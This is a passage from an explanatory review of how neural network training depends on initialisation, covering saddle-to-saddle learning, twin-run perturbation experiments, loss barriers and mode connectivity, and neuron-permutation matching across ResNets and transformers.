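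The runs also share an internal structure, because small, balanced starts determine the hidden activity up to a rotation. If similarity is the dot product of two items' hidden activities, each item ends with a similarity of about 1.59 to itself, 0.59 to its closest relative and 0.23 to the other two. In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, two networks from different small starts had nearly identical similarity matrices, although their individual neurons responded differently. This is sameness in the fifth sense if the measure of activity ignores rotations. It doesn't require separate groups of neurons for animals and plants, so it isn't evidence of modules in the wiring.

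### Pathways that race

Linear networks cannot ignore an input in one context and use it in another. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) adds gates that switch parts of a linear network on or off for each example. Each route through the network then learns like a deep linear network, coupled to the other routes by the weights they share. The gates let the network compute nonlinear functions, but the researchers set the gates in advance, so the theory does not explain how a network would learn its own gates.

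For the exclusive-or task, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on, the researchers built a gated network with four pathways. They trained ordinary ReLU networks ten times from small random weights. All ten runs closely followed the learning curve calculated for the gated network.

The race also appears in a larger task, where a network has ten input ports and ten output ports. An item arrives at one input port, and the network has to report its features at one output port, so there are 100 possible routes. The network could fit the training data with a separate hidden pathway for each route or with one pathway shared by all of them.

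The shared pathway learns faster because its weights receive gradients from every route. If P routes share a hidden pathway, the learning rate in the reduced equations is proportional to P for the hidden weights and to √P for the input and output weights. With P = 100, these rates are 100 and 10 times those of a separate pathway. The shared pathway therefore removes most of the error before the separate ones have grown, as the larger weight did in the two-input example with k = 3. Here, though, the lead comes from faster learning rather than from the initial weights.

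The advantage shrinks when training covers fewer routes. In simulations, the network reliably learned the shared solution once training covered about 40% of the routes, and it then also worked on untrained routes. Below that threshold, errors on untrained routes were large. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold on image tasks with 1,600 and 10,000 routes. These results concern the fourth sense of sameness, the rule a network follows on unfamiliar data.

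### ReLU networks and attention

A deep linear network initialised with small weights begins near the saddle at zero. It leaves as the first mode grows, slows down near another saddle where it has learned only that mode, and leaves again as the next mode grows. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning. The loss alternates between plateaus and sudden drops.

Transformers use attention heads to combine information from different positions in their input. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied attention without softmax, the function that usually turns attention scores into proportions. The network was given pairs (x, y) from a linear rule and had to predict y for a new x. If x has D dimensions, there are 2ᴰ functions at which training can pause, one for each set of directions the network might have learned. When the initial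 weights are small, training passes through only D + 1 of these functions, and the network learns directions in order of their variance in the data.

With D = 4, that is 5 functions out of 16. Six runs from different random starts all plateaued at the same losses, as predicted. The theory assumes small initial weights and gradient flow, and part of it relies on an approximate form for the weights, which simulations supported. With softmax attention, the loss also fell in several drops, but the paper has no proof for that case.

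The initial weights can still determine which head learns each direction. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) traced this to the same kind of early growth as in the two-input example with k = 3. But heads in one layer are interchangeable, so runs in which different heads learn the same directions can have the same solution up to symmetry.

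Zhang and colleagues proved that the resting points of a narrow network also exist in wider networks of the same type, including deep ones. Their analysis of how training moves between these points covers only two-layer networks with simple activation functions and relies partly on heuristic arguments. For deep networks, they offer simulations and a conjecture. Networks with tanh neurons are probably an exception, because they begin like linear networks but need not approach the next saddle.

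Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, kept the softmax. They trained small transformers with three attention heads on sequences in which each symbol depended on the previous 12, which were divided into three groups of different importance. All three heads first attended to the most important group. One head then shifted to the second group, and another later shifted to the third.

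The proofs cover a simpler regression task with orthogonal features of distinct strengths and heads that start nearly identical. If the heads start within ε of a perfectly symmetrical state, they stay within √ε of the path that state would follow for a time proportional to ln(1/ε), so a smaller initial difference guarantees that they stay close to it for longer. In the experiments, exactly identical heads learned the first pattern but no others.

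Other proofs cover different parts of the problem:

- Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, described two-layer learning as alternating steps in which a dormant neuron activates and the active neurons then reduce the loss. They proved that this description matches gradient flow for diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own chain of weights, as the starting weights shrink to zero. For networks learning modular addition, it predicts that Fourier features (waves of different frequencies) appear in decreasing order of coefficient size.
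- *Focus and Dilution* (2026) proves that in the first stage of training a small attention model, the weights outside the attention block align with a single direction, while the query and key weights that control attention stay near zero.
- *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) notes that earlier theory for deep nonlinear networks relied on their equivalence to linear ones. For deep ReLU networks, *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* proves that along the best escape route from zero, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. In layer 16 that means at least twice as large. The result limits the form of the first escape but doesn't show that every start takes the same one.

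According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proving that saddle-to-saddle learning occurs throughout training is an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

### Where the start still decides

Large starting weights weaken the argument because a later mode then needs only a small head start to catch up with an earlier one. In the tree example, if the animal–plant split starts at 0.1, the canary–salmon split can catch up by starting only 1.7 times as strong. When Saxe and colleagues trained two linear networks from different large starting weights in 2018, the networks computed the same function but had different similarity matrices. In the 2022 routing task, networks with large starting weights fitted the trained routes but failed on the untrained ones. Their hidden activity still reflected the random starting connections, and each input port had its own representation.

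The arrangement of the initial weights matters as well as their size. Zhang and colleagues also observed learning in stages when a linear network started from large weights arranged to make it act like a narrower one.

Equally strong modes can produce lasting differences when a network has too few hidden neurons to learn them all. With three hidden neurons, the four-item network can learn what all items share, the animal–plant split and one more mode. That third mode can separate the canary from the salmon while the oak and rose get identical outputs, separate the oak from the rose while the canary and salmon get identical outputs, or be a mixture of the two. All of these solutions have the same loss, so the initialisation determines which function the network learns. Stopping training early can have the same effect in a wider network.

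Yüksel and colleagues also tested three equally important groups of symbols. Random differences at initialisation decided which group the network learned first, and it then learned the other two together. When the groups overlapped, several sparse solutions could fit the data, and the initialisation could influence which one the network reached. In modular addition, if each number has its own input neuron, every Fourier frequency has the same coefficient size, so the data also do not determine which one the network learns first.

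Redundant features violate the assumption of uncorrelated inputs, and their effect depends on the architecture. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training, a fully connected linear network receives no gradient along x₁ − x₂, so its first-layer weights in that direction keep their small initial values. The trained network therefore relies almost equally on both inputs from any small initialisation. With separate chains and k = 3, the network instead relies almost entirely on whichever input starts with the larger weight.

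Redundant features may also differ in how easy they are to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested networks on data where a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the answer perfectly. The networks relied on the simple feature. Scrambling it reduced their performance to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones left their classification perfect. This held across several architectures, on both synthetic and image data.

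## Experiments that perturb a single run

Both kinds of theory could apply to ordinary networks. A real dataset contains strong patterns, which favour one order of learning, and near-ties, which a tiny difference could break. To find out how large a difference must be to change the solution, researchers copy a single network, introduce a known difference between the copies and let both finish training. Comparing runs from unrelated starting weights cannot show this, because such runs differ in every weight.

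### Copying a network partway through training

The design has five steps:

1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Introduce a difference, either in the weights of one copy or in the random choices that the rest of training will use.
4. Train both copies to the end.
5. Compare the two finished networks.

Repeating this for many values of k shows when in training the difference matters.

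In 2020, Frankle and colleagues introduced this design and called it instability analysis. Their copies had the same weights at step k, but then saw the training images in different orders and with different random changes to the images. After training, they measured the error at 30 points along the straight line between the copies' weights. The result therefore concerns the second sense of sameness, whether two networks share a basin.

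They tested five networks on three sets of images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). When they made the copies before any training, only the smallest network, LeNet, had a barrier below their 2% threshold. For the other four, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing, so sharing every starting weight did not put two runs in the same basin. Copies made later did end up linearly connected:

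| Network | Images | Copies stay connected from |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | The start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 (1.5% of training) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 (3%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 (20%) |

Copies made later in training also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same trend. Frankle and colleagues tested this by giving ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copies the full number of training steps, with the learning-rate schedule restarted, whatever the value of k. The barriers were indistinguishable from those found without the extra training. The ImageNet results depend more on whether they are measured on test or training images. The figures given here are for test images. On training images, ResNet-50 took longer to become stable, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point tested.

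The timing can also change when the dataset stays the same. When Frankle and colleagues deleted most of ResNet-50's weights, keeping those that were largest at the end of a complete run, copies of the remaining network stayed connected from epoch 5 instead of epoch 18.

*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. Barriers were again lower when the copies were made later. But the curvature (how sharply the loss rises around a point) still varied along the line between late copies, so two networks can share a basin and still be in rather different parts of it.

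*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, describes the method as standard and notes that other disturbances can replace the change in data order. This is useful because a different data order pushes the copies apart at every step, so it cannot show whether one small disturbance would have been enough to separate them.

### Changing one weight by one bit

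In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10 with every source of randomness fixed. They then repeated the run after making the smallest possible change to the initial value of one weight in the first layer. They changed its last binary digit, which could turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

The accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, at epoch 500, the gap had closed to about 0.1 points, with both networks near 90%. Their predictions on individual images had not come back together, however. Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment 100 times, choosing a different weight each time, and compared the results with other sources of variation:

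| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| All the starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Small numerical variations in the graphics processor | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| Every source together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The networks disagreed about half as often as they would have if their mistakes had never overlapped, and the rate was almost the same whether their starting weights were unrelated or differed in a single bit. Starting close together therefore did not make these networks more alike in the third sense of sameness. Summers and Dinneen found the same with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet (20.6% disagreement after a one-bit change and 20.7% when every source of randomness varied) and with a small language model (17.7% and 17.4%).

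Linear classifiers and networks trained on MNIST were exceptions. After a one-bit change, linear classifiers followed nearly the same path and ended with identical predictions, but adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back. On MNIST, an easy task where accuracy was above 99%, nearly identical starts preserved some extra similarity. Networks disagreed on 0.30% of images after a one-bit change, compared with 0.56% when all sources of randomness varied.

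Summers and Dinneen also tested whether early training was especially sensitive. They trained networks identically for varying numbers of epochs before letting the random choices differ. The spread in final accuracy was nearly as large when the differences began after epoch 50, a tenth of the way through training, as when they began at the start, and it fell only gradually as they began later. This appears to conflict with the result for ResNet-20, whose copies stayed connected if they split 3% of the way through training or later.

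The experiments differed in what they measured, as well as in their networks and training schedules. Two networks in the same basin can be linearly connected and still make different mistakes. So even if early training determines which basin a network ends up in, later randomness can still determine many of its individual predictions.

### Deterministic twins

Kwok and colleagues (2025) combined the two methods, applying one measured push at a chosen step and keeping everything else the same. The twins trained on the same images in the same order with the same random changes, and the hardware ran in a deterministic mode. Without the push, the twins finished with exactly the same weights.

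If θ is the network's weights at step t, the pushed twin continues from

θ′ = θ + σε

where ε has about the same overall size as the starting weights and σ sets the strength of the push. A push with σ = 0.0001 is 0.01% of the size of the starting weights. There were two ways to choose the direction of ε. A batch perturbation follows the gradient from a random minibatch, and so imitates one extra training step. A Gaussian perturbation draws a random number for each weight from the distribution used at initialisation, so it can point almost anywhere.

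The main experiment trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps of SGD. A batch perturbation of 0.01% at the start of training produced a large barrier between the two trained copies of the network. The researchers then perturbed fewer and fewer weights. Perturbing a single weight was still enough, even though the change was well below the numerical noise of ordinary hardware.

The same pushes had much less effect around step 125, 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through training, only pushes of about 10% produced any barrier. The learning rate warmed up over the first 2% of training, so it was still rising at step 125. Smaller training steps therefore cannot explain the early gain in stability, and the weights must have reached a less sensitive region.

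Near initialisation, batch and Gaussian perturbations both led to large barriers, so the direction of the perturbation mattered little. Later in training, the network was more stable to Gaussian perturbations than to batch perturbations of the same size, so measurements of stability at that stage depend on the type of perturbation used.

Kwok and colleagues also repeated the 2020 design, in which two copies of a network see the data in different orders from step k onwards. A single perturbation, scaled to match the usual noise in one SGD step, gave lower barriers than this continuing noise. If one perturbation is enough to separate the copies, training them with different data orders should separate them at least as much.

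The researchers also compared the twins' activity in the last block of layers, using a measure that ignores rotations. Earlier and larger pushes led to less similar activity. Pairs with higher barriers also had less similar activity, but even twins with no barrier differed somewhat. Averaging the outputs of two twins improved test accuracy more when their activity differed more. So the twins also differed to some extent in the fifth sense, although the experiment did not identify what either network computed.

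### Width, warm-up, batch size and optimiser

Instability varies with the network and the training recipe. The most stable design that Kwok and colleagues tested was ResNet-8, a wider and shallower network with a similar number of weights. They suggest that wide networks train more like models that are linear in their weights. That would fit the finding that a one-bit change hardly affected linear classifiers.

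Warming up the learning rate over 20% of training instead of 2% also made the network more stable. Combining the longer warm-up with the wider network helped more than either change alone, but perturbing the network at initialisation still produced barriers. Training was less stable with AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight-decay step, than with SGD, even with the weight decay turned off.

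The evidence on batch size is unclear because the paper's main text and an appendix conflict. According to the main text, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 improved stability, in line with earlier work, but according to the appendix, it led to higher barriers. The large-batch runs also had only 10,000 steps. The results for weight decay conflict too, as it is described as harmful to stability in the main text and slightly helpful in the appendix. All these settings ended with test accuracies between 88% and 90%, so accuracy did not indicate how stable training had been.

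### Whether the twins differ only in the order of their neurons

A barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function, as with the two absolute-value networks whose neurons were swapped. Kwok and colleagues therefore applied weight matching to the twins, but it did not lower the barriers. Because weight matching does somewhat lower the barrier between networks from unrelated starts, they argue that the twins have probably learned different functions and are not reordered copies.

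Weight matching searches for an ordering of the neurons that brings the weights close together, which is not always the ordering with the lowest barrier, so stronger matching methods might succeed where it failed. The differences in activity and the benefit of averaging outputs are better evidence that the twins differ in function, because neither depends on the order of the neurons.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) connects barriers to the contents of the weight matrices. Singular value decomposition splits each matrix into patterns of different strengths. Random pushes disturbed training long before the strongest patterns had settled. As the pushes grew, the barrier between the finished networks rose, and the close agreement between their strongest patterns disappeared at the same time.

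The paper's tentative explanation is that averaging two networks preserves the strong patterns they share but weakens those they don't. If both networks contain a pattern P at strength 10, their average also contains P at strength 10 and should still work. If one network has P at strength 10 and the other has an unrelated pattern Q at strength 10, the average has both at strength 5, and neither network's method survives intact. Weak patterns can differ without doing much harm because the network depends on them less.

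*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports a conjecture by Lubana and colleagues that two solutions must work differently if a barrier remains between them however the neurons are reordered. In their experiments, networks deliberately built to work differently did have barriers between them. This supports the converse of the conjecture, but leaves open whether networks that work in the same way could also have a barrier between them.

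### How fast the twins separate

In a simple model of an unstable system, a small distance d between two paths grows exponentially:

d(t) ≈ d(0)e^(λt)

A push ten times larger keeps the paths ten times farther apart for as long as the formula holds. Kwok and colleagues measured the distance between the twins' weights and the barrier throughout training, and neither grew exponentially. The curves were nearly the same for small and large pushes.

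Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, found that small differences between runs can grow exponentially in a network with 64 hidden neurons, trained on MNIST by full-batch gradient descent. They changed each starting weight by at most 0.00000001 and compared the runs using a single number that summarises the whole network at each epoch. At a learning rate of 10, the difference in this number grew exponentially for about 30 epochs and then levelled off. This sensitivity appeared only at some learning rates. At a rate of about 7.5, it occurred from nearly every starting point, and the network also reached 90% test accuracy in the fewest epochs.

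The two findings may be compatible. Because each step uses the whole training set, 30 epochs are 30 steps, about 0.1% of the 25,000-step ResNet-20 run. A burst that short would be almost invisible on a graph of the full run.

The one-bit experiment also suggests that differences grow quickly early in training. The two networks' accuracies already differed after one epoch, which was about 98 steps. For the initial difference to grow a million-fold in that time, it would have to increase by about 15% per step. Once the distance between the networks has levelled off, the size of the initial change no longer matters much, which would explain why changing one bit had nearly the same effect as a completely new start.

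### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a new task, so the starting weights are far from random. As one might expect, small pushes mattered less in image classifiers during fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When they started fine-tuning from a late checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), pushes of up to 1% at the start produced no measurable barrier.

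The twins' weights still diverged. They ended 39.4 apart after a push of 0.001%, and 40.4 apart after a push a thousand times larger. Training can therefore be very sensitive to a small push and still take both twins to the same basin.

Language models behaved differently. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints from MultiBERT, a set of language models, at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining (their original training) and fine-tuned them on several language tasks. On two of these tasks, deciding whether a passage answers a question and whether one sentence follows from another, the checkpoint with the longest pretraining led to the highest barriers and the best test accuracy. On the question task, accuracy after fine-tuning was 91% from the last checkpoint and 84% from the first.

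OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, showed a similar trend. The researchers took checkpoints at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens and fine-tuned each on school mathematics problems. Later checkpoints gave higher barriers. In a comparison of image transformers, a model with an extra round of training before fine-tuning had barriers about ten times as high as a similar model without it.

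Kwok and colleagues speculate that long pretraining fits a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle when the task changes. They did not test this explanation, and they averaged only two runs for each fine-tuning result, but the results show that stability gained on one task may not carry over to the next. Barriers alone do not show whether the two copies of a run follow different rules on unfamiliar inputs.

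### Branching points or a sensitive period

The twin runs show that small early changes alter where a run ends, but not that the run passed a branching point with a limited set of distinct endpoints. Twins would also diverge if there were a sensitive period without branches, in which every perturbation led to a slightly different endpoint.

A direct test would be to push copies of one network in different directions at the same training step, then sort the trained networks into groups. If training had a few branches, barriers would be low within each group and high between groups. Copies made after the branching point would all fall into one group. Kwok and colleagues compared each pushed network only with its unpushed twin, so their barriers cannot reveal such groups.

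Jiménez-González and colleagues made 250 small changes to each of ten starting points, reduced each trained network to one number and measured the gaps between neighbouring numbers. If the networks had formed a few tight groups, there would have been many tiny gaps and a few large ones. Instead, the gaps followed a continuous distribution, which had the same shape for all ten starting points once the researchers adjusted for scale. This is weak evidence against the networks reaching only a small set of solutions. But one number is a very coarse summary of about 50,000 weights, and separate groups of networks could have overlapping values.

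The ResNet-20 results look more like a sensitive period that fades. The size of perturbation needed to produce a barrier kept growing throughout training, with no sharp step after which perturbations stopped producing one. However, each result is an average over three runs, which can look smooth even if each run has a sharp transition at a different time. If the early basins are riddled, as Ly and Gong proposed, different outcomes would be mixed together at every scale, so there would be no single branching point.

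Sensitivity can also return, or persist, well after the start of training. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. At each of ten checkpoints, they made twins by changing the weights by 0.001%, then trained both twins on the same data. When they made the change at step 2,000, the twins disagreed on the most likely next token in 35.7% of cases only 200 steps later. The twins also gave different answers to 28 of 200 questions about everyday physical situations, yet both had an accuracy of 56.0%. When they made the same change at step 4,000, none of the 200 answers differed.

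After 1,000 more training steps, the gap between the checkpoints remained, with disagreement at about 27% for the earlier one and at most 1.5% for the later one. The loss hardly changed in either case. Many of the changed predictions were near-ties, where a slight shift in probability changed the top token.

Much of this pattern probably comes from the learning rate, which the schedule lowered along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Leaving aside the warm-up, it was about 69% of the peak at step 2,000 and 19% at step 4,000. Across the ten checkpoints, the learning rate had a correlation of 0.984 with how far apart the twins' training steps ended up, compared with 0.640 for a sensitivity score that Liu and colleagues had designed for the purpose.

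They also compared checkpoints from different runs at the same step, where the learning rate and loss were nearly the same. The checkpoint with the higher score was usually barely more sensitive than the other. However, the highest-scoring checkpoints in three runs came at steps 2,000, 1,500 and 3,500, so the score did not simply follow the schedule.

Neither finding identifies a point at which training branches towards different solutions. A high learning rate can amplify any small difference, whether or not training is at such a point. Liu and colleagues did not measure barriers, so the twins that disagreed on a third of tokens may still have shared a basin. Their experiment also began well after the earliest steps, when the ResNet-20 became more stable while its learning rate was rising. Stability seems to depend on the state of the weights early in training, and at least partly on the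 size of the training steps later.

Smaller steps have a drawback, as Ly and Gong also found. Liu and colleagues damped the updates during the most sensitive periods, which cut the disagreement from 35.7% to 0.83% but raised the model's loss on unseen text from 3.92 to 4.03.

The size of a perturbation also has to include changes to the optimiser's state, not just the weights. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and these affect every later step. When Liu and colleagues changed only the averages, the two copies of the network separated about as much as when they changed the weights. A copy with identical weights but a slightly different optimiser history therefore already counts as perturbed.

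### How long training remembers the starting scale

Training can remove the effect of some properties of the starting weights while others still influence the final solution. Das and colleagues (May 2026) measured how much the starting scale of the weights still matters after training, using a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 from 25 scales. They define initialisation memory as the difference between the highest and lowest average test accuracies across the scales. A value of zero means that the starting scale no longer affects average accuracy.

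With minibatches of 128, the spread depended strongly on the training recipe:

| Recipe | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong L2 penalty | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Well-tuned SGD | 0.0 |

The well-tuned recipe used a learning rate of 0.1, momentum (which carries part of each step into the next), weight decay and random changes to the images. It had the best accuracy, 94.2%. Training the first recipe for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left its spread almost unchanged, so too little training does not explain the large spread.

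The two-weight network abx shows why longer training need not help. Gradient flow preserves the starting imbalance a² − b², and gradient descent with small steps barely reduces it. With a learning rate of 0.001, each step removes about a millionth of the imbalance while the error is still large. Once ab = 1, the error is zero, so further steps leave the imbalance unchanged.

An L2 penalty of strength λ keeps working after the network fits the data. Under gradient flow it shrinks the imbalance like e^(−2λt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Das and colleagues therefore measure forgetting by quantities that add up over K steps, and not by epochs:

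- ηλK for an L2 penalty
- η²K/b for the noise in SGD, where b is the minibatch size
- ηK for adaptive methods such as Adam

These formulas come from simple models, but they roughly predicted the results for the ResNet-9. With a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.001, ηλK was about 0.94 and the spread was still 17.4 points. With λ = 0.005, ηλK was about 4.7 and the spread fell below 1 point. In the two-weight network, the first value would leave about 15% of the original imbalance and the second less than 0.01%. For plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, η²K/b was only about 0.012 even after 5,000 epochs. Larger minibatches make η²K/b smaller because each epoch has fewer steps and each step has less noise.

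Training can erase the effect of the initial scale without moving a run out of the basin it entered. With a small L2 penalty, the two-weight network moves from (2, 0.5) to nearly (1, 1), and from (−2, −0.5) to nearly (−1, −1). The penalty gradually removes the imbalance between the weights completely in both runs, but a + b keeps its sign, so a barrier of about ½ remains between the two solutions.

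The measure of initialisation memory could not detect which basin a run enters. It averages accuracy over seeds, so runs can enter different basins at every scale and still give a spread of zero, as long as the basins are about equally good. The ResNet-20 twins, for example, started at the same scale and reached about the same accuracy, but changing one starting weight was enough to leave a barrier between them at the end of training.

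## Whether different basins are reordered copies of one another

A barrier can separate two copies of the same solution, as it did for the two absolute-value networks. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this explains most barriers between independent runs. They proposed that if a network is wide enough, SGD almost always reaches solutions that have no barriers between them once their neurons are suitably reordered. A tiny early difference could then determine which copy of the basin a run enters, but every copy would contain the same functions.

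The difficulty of the conjecture depends on how freely one may choose the orderings. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) defines a weak form in which each pair of networks may have its own reordering. A stronger form gives each network a single ordering that must work with all the others. The formal statement by Entezari and colleagues is stricter still, because a reordered network A must connect to every other solution without reordering that solution. Any two other solutions B and C would then have a low-loss path between them, made of a straight line from B to the reordered A and another from there to C.

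Entezari and colleagues' proof covers only untrained networks with one hidden layer. It shows that, with a suitable reordering, the output of the blended network approaches the blend of the two networks' outputs as the number of neurons h grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks like h^(−1/(2d+4)), where d is the number of inputs. Halving the bound takes about 17 million times as many neurons for d = 10, and about 10⁴⁷³ times as many for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so the bound is not useful at realistic widths. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate another network. They found that as width increases, the barrier left after reordering falls, rises and falls again, a pattern known as double descent.

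### Curved paths between solutions

If the path may bend, one spare neuron is enough to join two reordered copies of a network without changing its function at any point. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 have input weights w₁ and w₂ and output weights a₁ and a₂, and neuron 3 has an output weight of zero. The following steps swap neurons 1 and 2:

1. Change neuron 3's input weight to w₁, which has no effect because its output weight is zero.
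2. Shift the output weight a₁ gradually from neuron 1 to neuron 3.
3. Change neuron 1's input weight to w₂, now that its output weight is zero.
4. Shift a₂ from neuron 2 to neuron 1.
5. Change neuron 2's input weight to w₁.
6. Shift a₁ from neuron 3 to neuron 2.

Entezari and colleagues cite a general result by Şimşek and colleagues (2021), who showed that adding one neuron to each layer connects all the reordered copies of a minimal solution.

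Zhao and colleagues found that in linear networks, any two solutions can be connected by reordering neurons and following a curved path. When the weight matrices are invertible, the solutions of a two-layer network fall into two separate pieces, according to whether the determinant of the first matrix is positive or negative. Swapping two hidden neurons changes the determinant's sign, so at most one swap puts any two solutions in the same piece. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) recounts an earlier proof that nonlinear networks are joined by low-loss paths, not necessarily straight, if they keep working after some of their weights are randomly removed and the rest rescaled. Kwok and colleagues suggest that most or all minima may be joined by such paths.

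### Searching for the right order

A ResNet-50's units can be ordered in about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ ways, too many to test them all. Entezari and colleagues instead used simulated annealing, which tries random changes to the ordering and keeps those that lower the barrier. This barely lowered the barrier when they matched five networks at once. It worked better when they matched two networks on easy datasets, but not when the networks were deep.

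They therefore turned to indirect evidence from more than 3,000 trained networks. They compared barriers between independent runs with barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single run, and found that both varied with width, depth and dataset in almost the same way. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because barriers of the same height can have different causes. In VGG and ResNet networks, both kinds of barrier were near their maximum. The search for a reordering that lowers the barrier also failed to lower it between the copies, even though undoing the known reordering would have removed it. The search's failure on independent runs is therefore little evidence that no such reordering exists.

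Better search methods followed within a year. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) compared three of them. Activation matching gives both networks the same inputs and pairs neurons that respond similarly. Weight matching uses no data and reorders one network's neurons to make the dot product of the two weight vectors as large as possible. For the absolute-value networks, the vectors (1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1) have a dot product of 0, and swapping the neurons of one network raises it to 4.

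In deeper networks, the best order for one layer's units depends on how the neighbouring layers are ordered, and finding the best order for all layers at once is computationally intractable. Weight matching therefore finds the best order for one layer while holding the rest fixed, moves to another layer, and repeats until nothing improves. The third method starts from that result and adjusts the ordering to lower the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. It took by far the most computation and gave the lowest barriers.

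All three methods produced zero barriers on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed the barrier between independently trained ResNet-20s, but only when the networks were about 32 times the usual width. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues also found no linear connectivity early in training. They constructed a pair of good solutions, not found by SGD, that no reordering could connect, so any general connectivity must depend on which solutions SGD finds. They noted that a failed search can hardly ever refute the conjecture, because an untried ordering might still work.

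In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) trained two fully connected networks on pictures of clothing, matched their neurons by activation, and then applied the same reordering to the networks' untrained starting weights. Averaging the two sets of starting weights after this reordering produced a network that classified images well above chance. They concluded that the reordered networks had been in the same loss valley from the start. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, did not show this effect, and barriers between trained ones usually remained after matching. The barriers grew at high learning rates, close to where training becomes unstable.

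The untrained networks reveal a weakness in the test. Neither had learned anything, so their shared valley cannot mean a shared learned solution. In an appendix, Benzing and colleagues also found good orderings from the training data alone, without training either network, and the averages performed about equally well. A layer of 2,048 neurons has about 10⁵⁸⁹⁴ orderings, so choosing one can store up to about 19,600 bits. The search can therefore put some knowledge of the task into the average.

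### Connectivity without any search

Very wide networks may not need matching. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of independently trained networks without reordering their neurons. For ResNet-20s at 32 times the usual width, accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points at the midpoint, compared with 5.1 after weight matching. For wide VGG-11s, the figures were 1.3 and 7.0. Accuracy also stayed high when they shuffled the neurons before averaging. Rescaling the averaged network's outputs to correct its confidence brought the loss barrier close to zero.

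The explanation is that two networks can share a wide set of weights without interfering. Suppose two absolute-value networks each have four hidden neurons, but one uses only the first two and the other only the last two. Averaging halves every input weight and every output weight, so each network contributes a quarter of its original output:

f_average(x) = ¼ f_A(x) + ¼ f_B(x)

The average behaves like a vote between the two networks, and the factor of ¼ does not change which class gets the highest score. The argument holds even if f_A and f_B are different functions. Ito and colleagues found that real wide networks came close to this pattern at every layer, but the pattern no longer held when weaker weight decay let the weight matrices use more independent directions. A zero barrier between very wide networks may therefore come from two different networks running side by side.

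*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies networks designed to make matching neurons across runs unnecessary at ordinary widths. Part of each weight matrix is fixed and identical in every run, for example by setting a random subset of weights to constants. This distinguishes the neurons from one another, so each may learn the same function from any random start. Some of these designs yield linearly connected runs without a search for matching neurons. Others fail because the inputs are redundant. A neuron that receives no input from one pixel may get the same information from neighbouring pixels and learn another neuron's function. The successful designs are good evidence that independent runs can find matching solutions, although the shared fixed weights help make the solutions match.

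### The larger symmetries of transformers

Reordering was never likely to be enough for transformers, which have many more symmetries. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Before a layer reads the stream, a normalisation step divides it by its overall size. A rotation does not change that size, so if G is a rotation,

norm(xG) = norm(x)G

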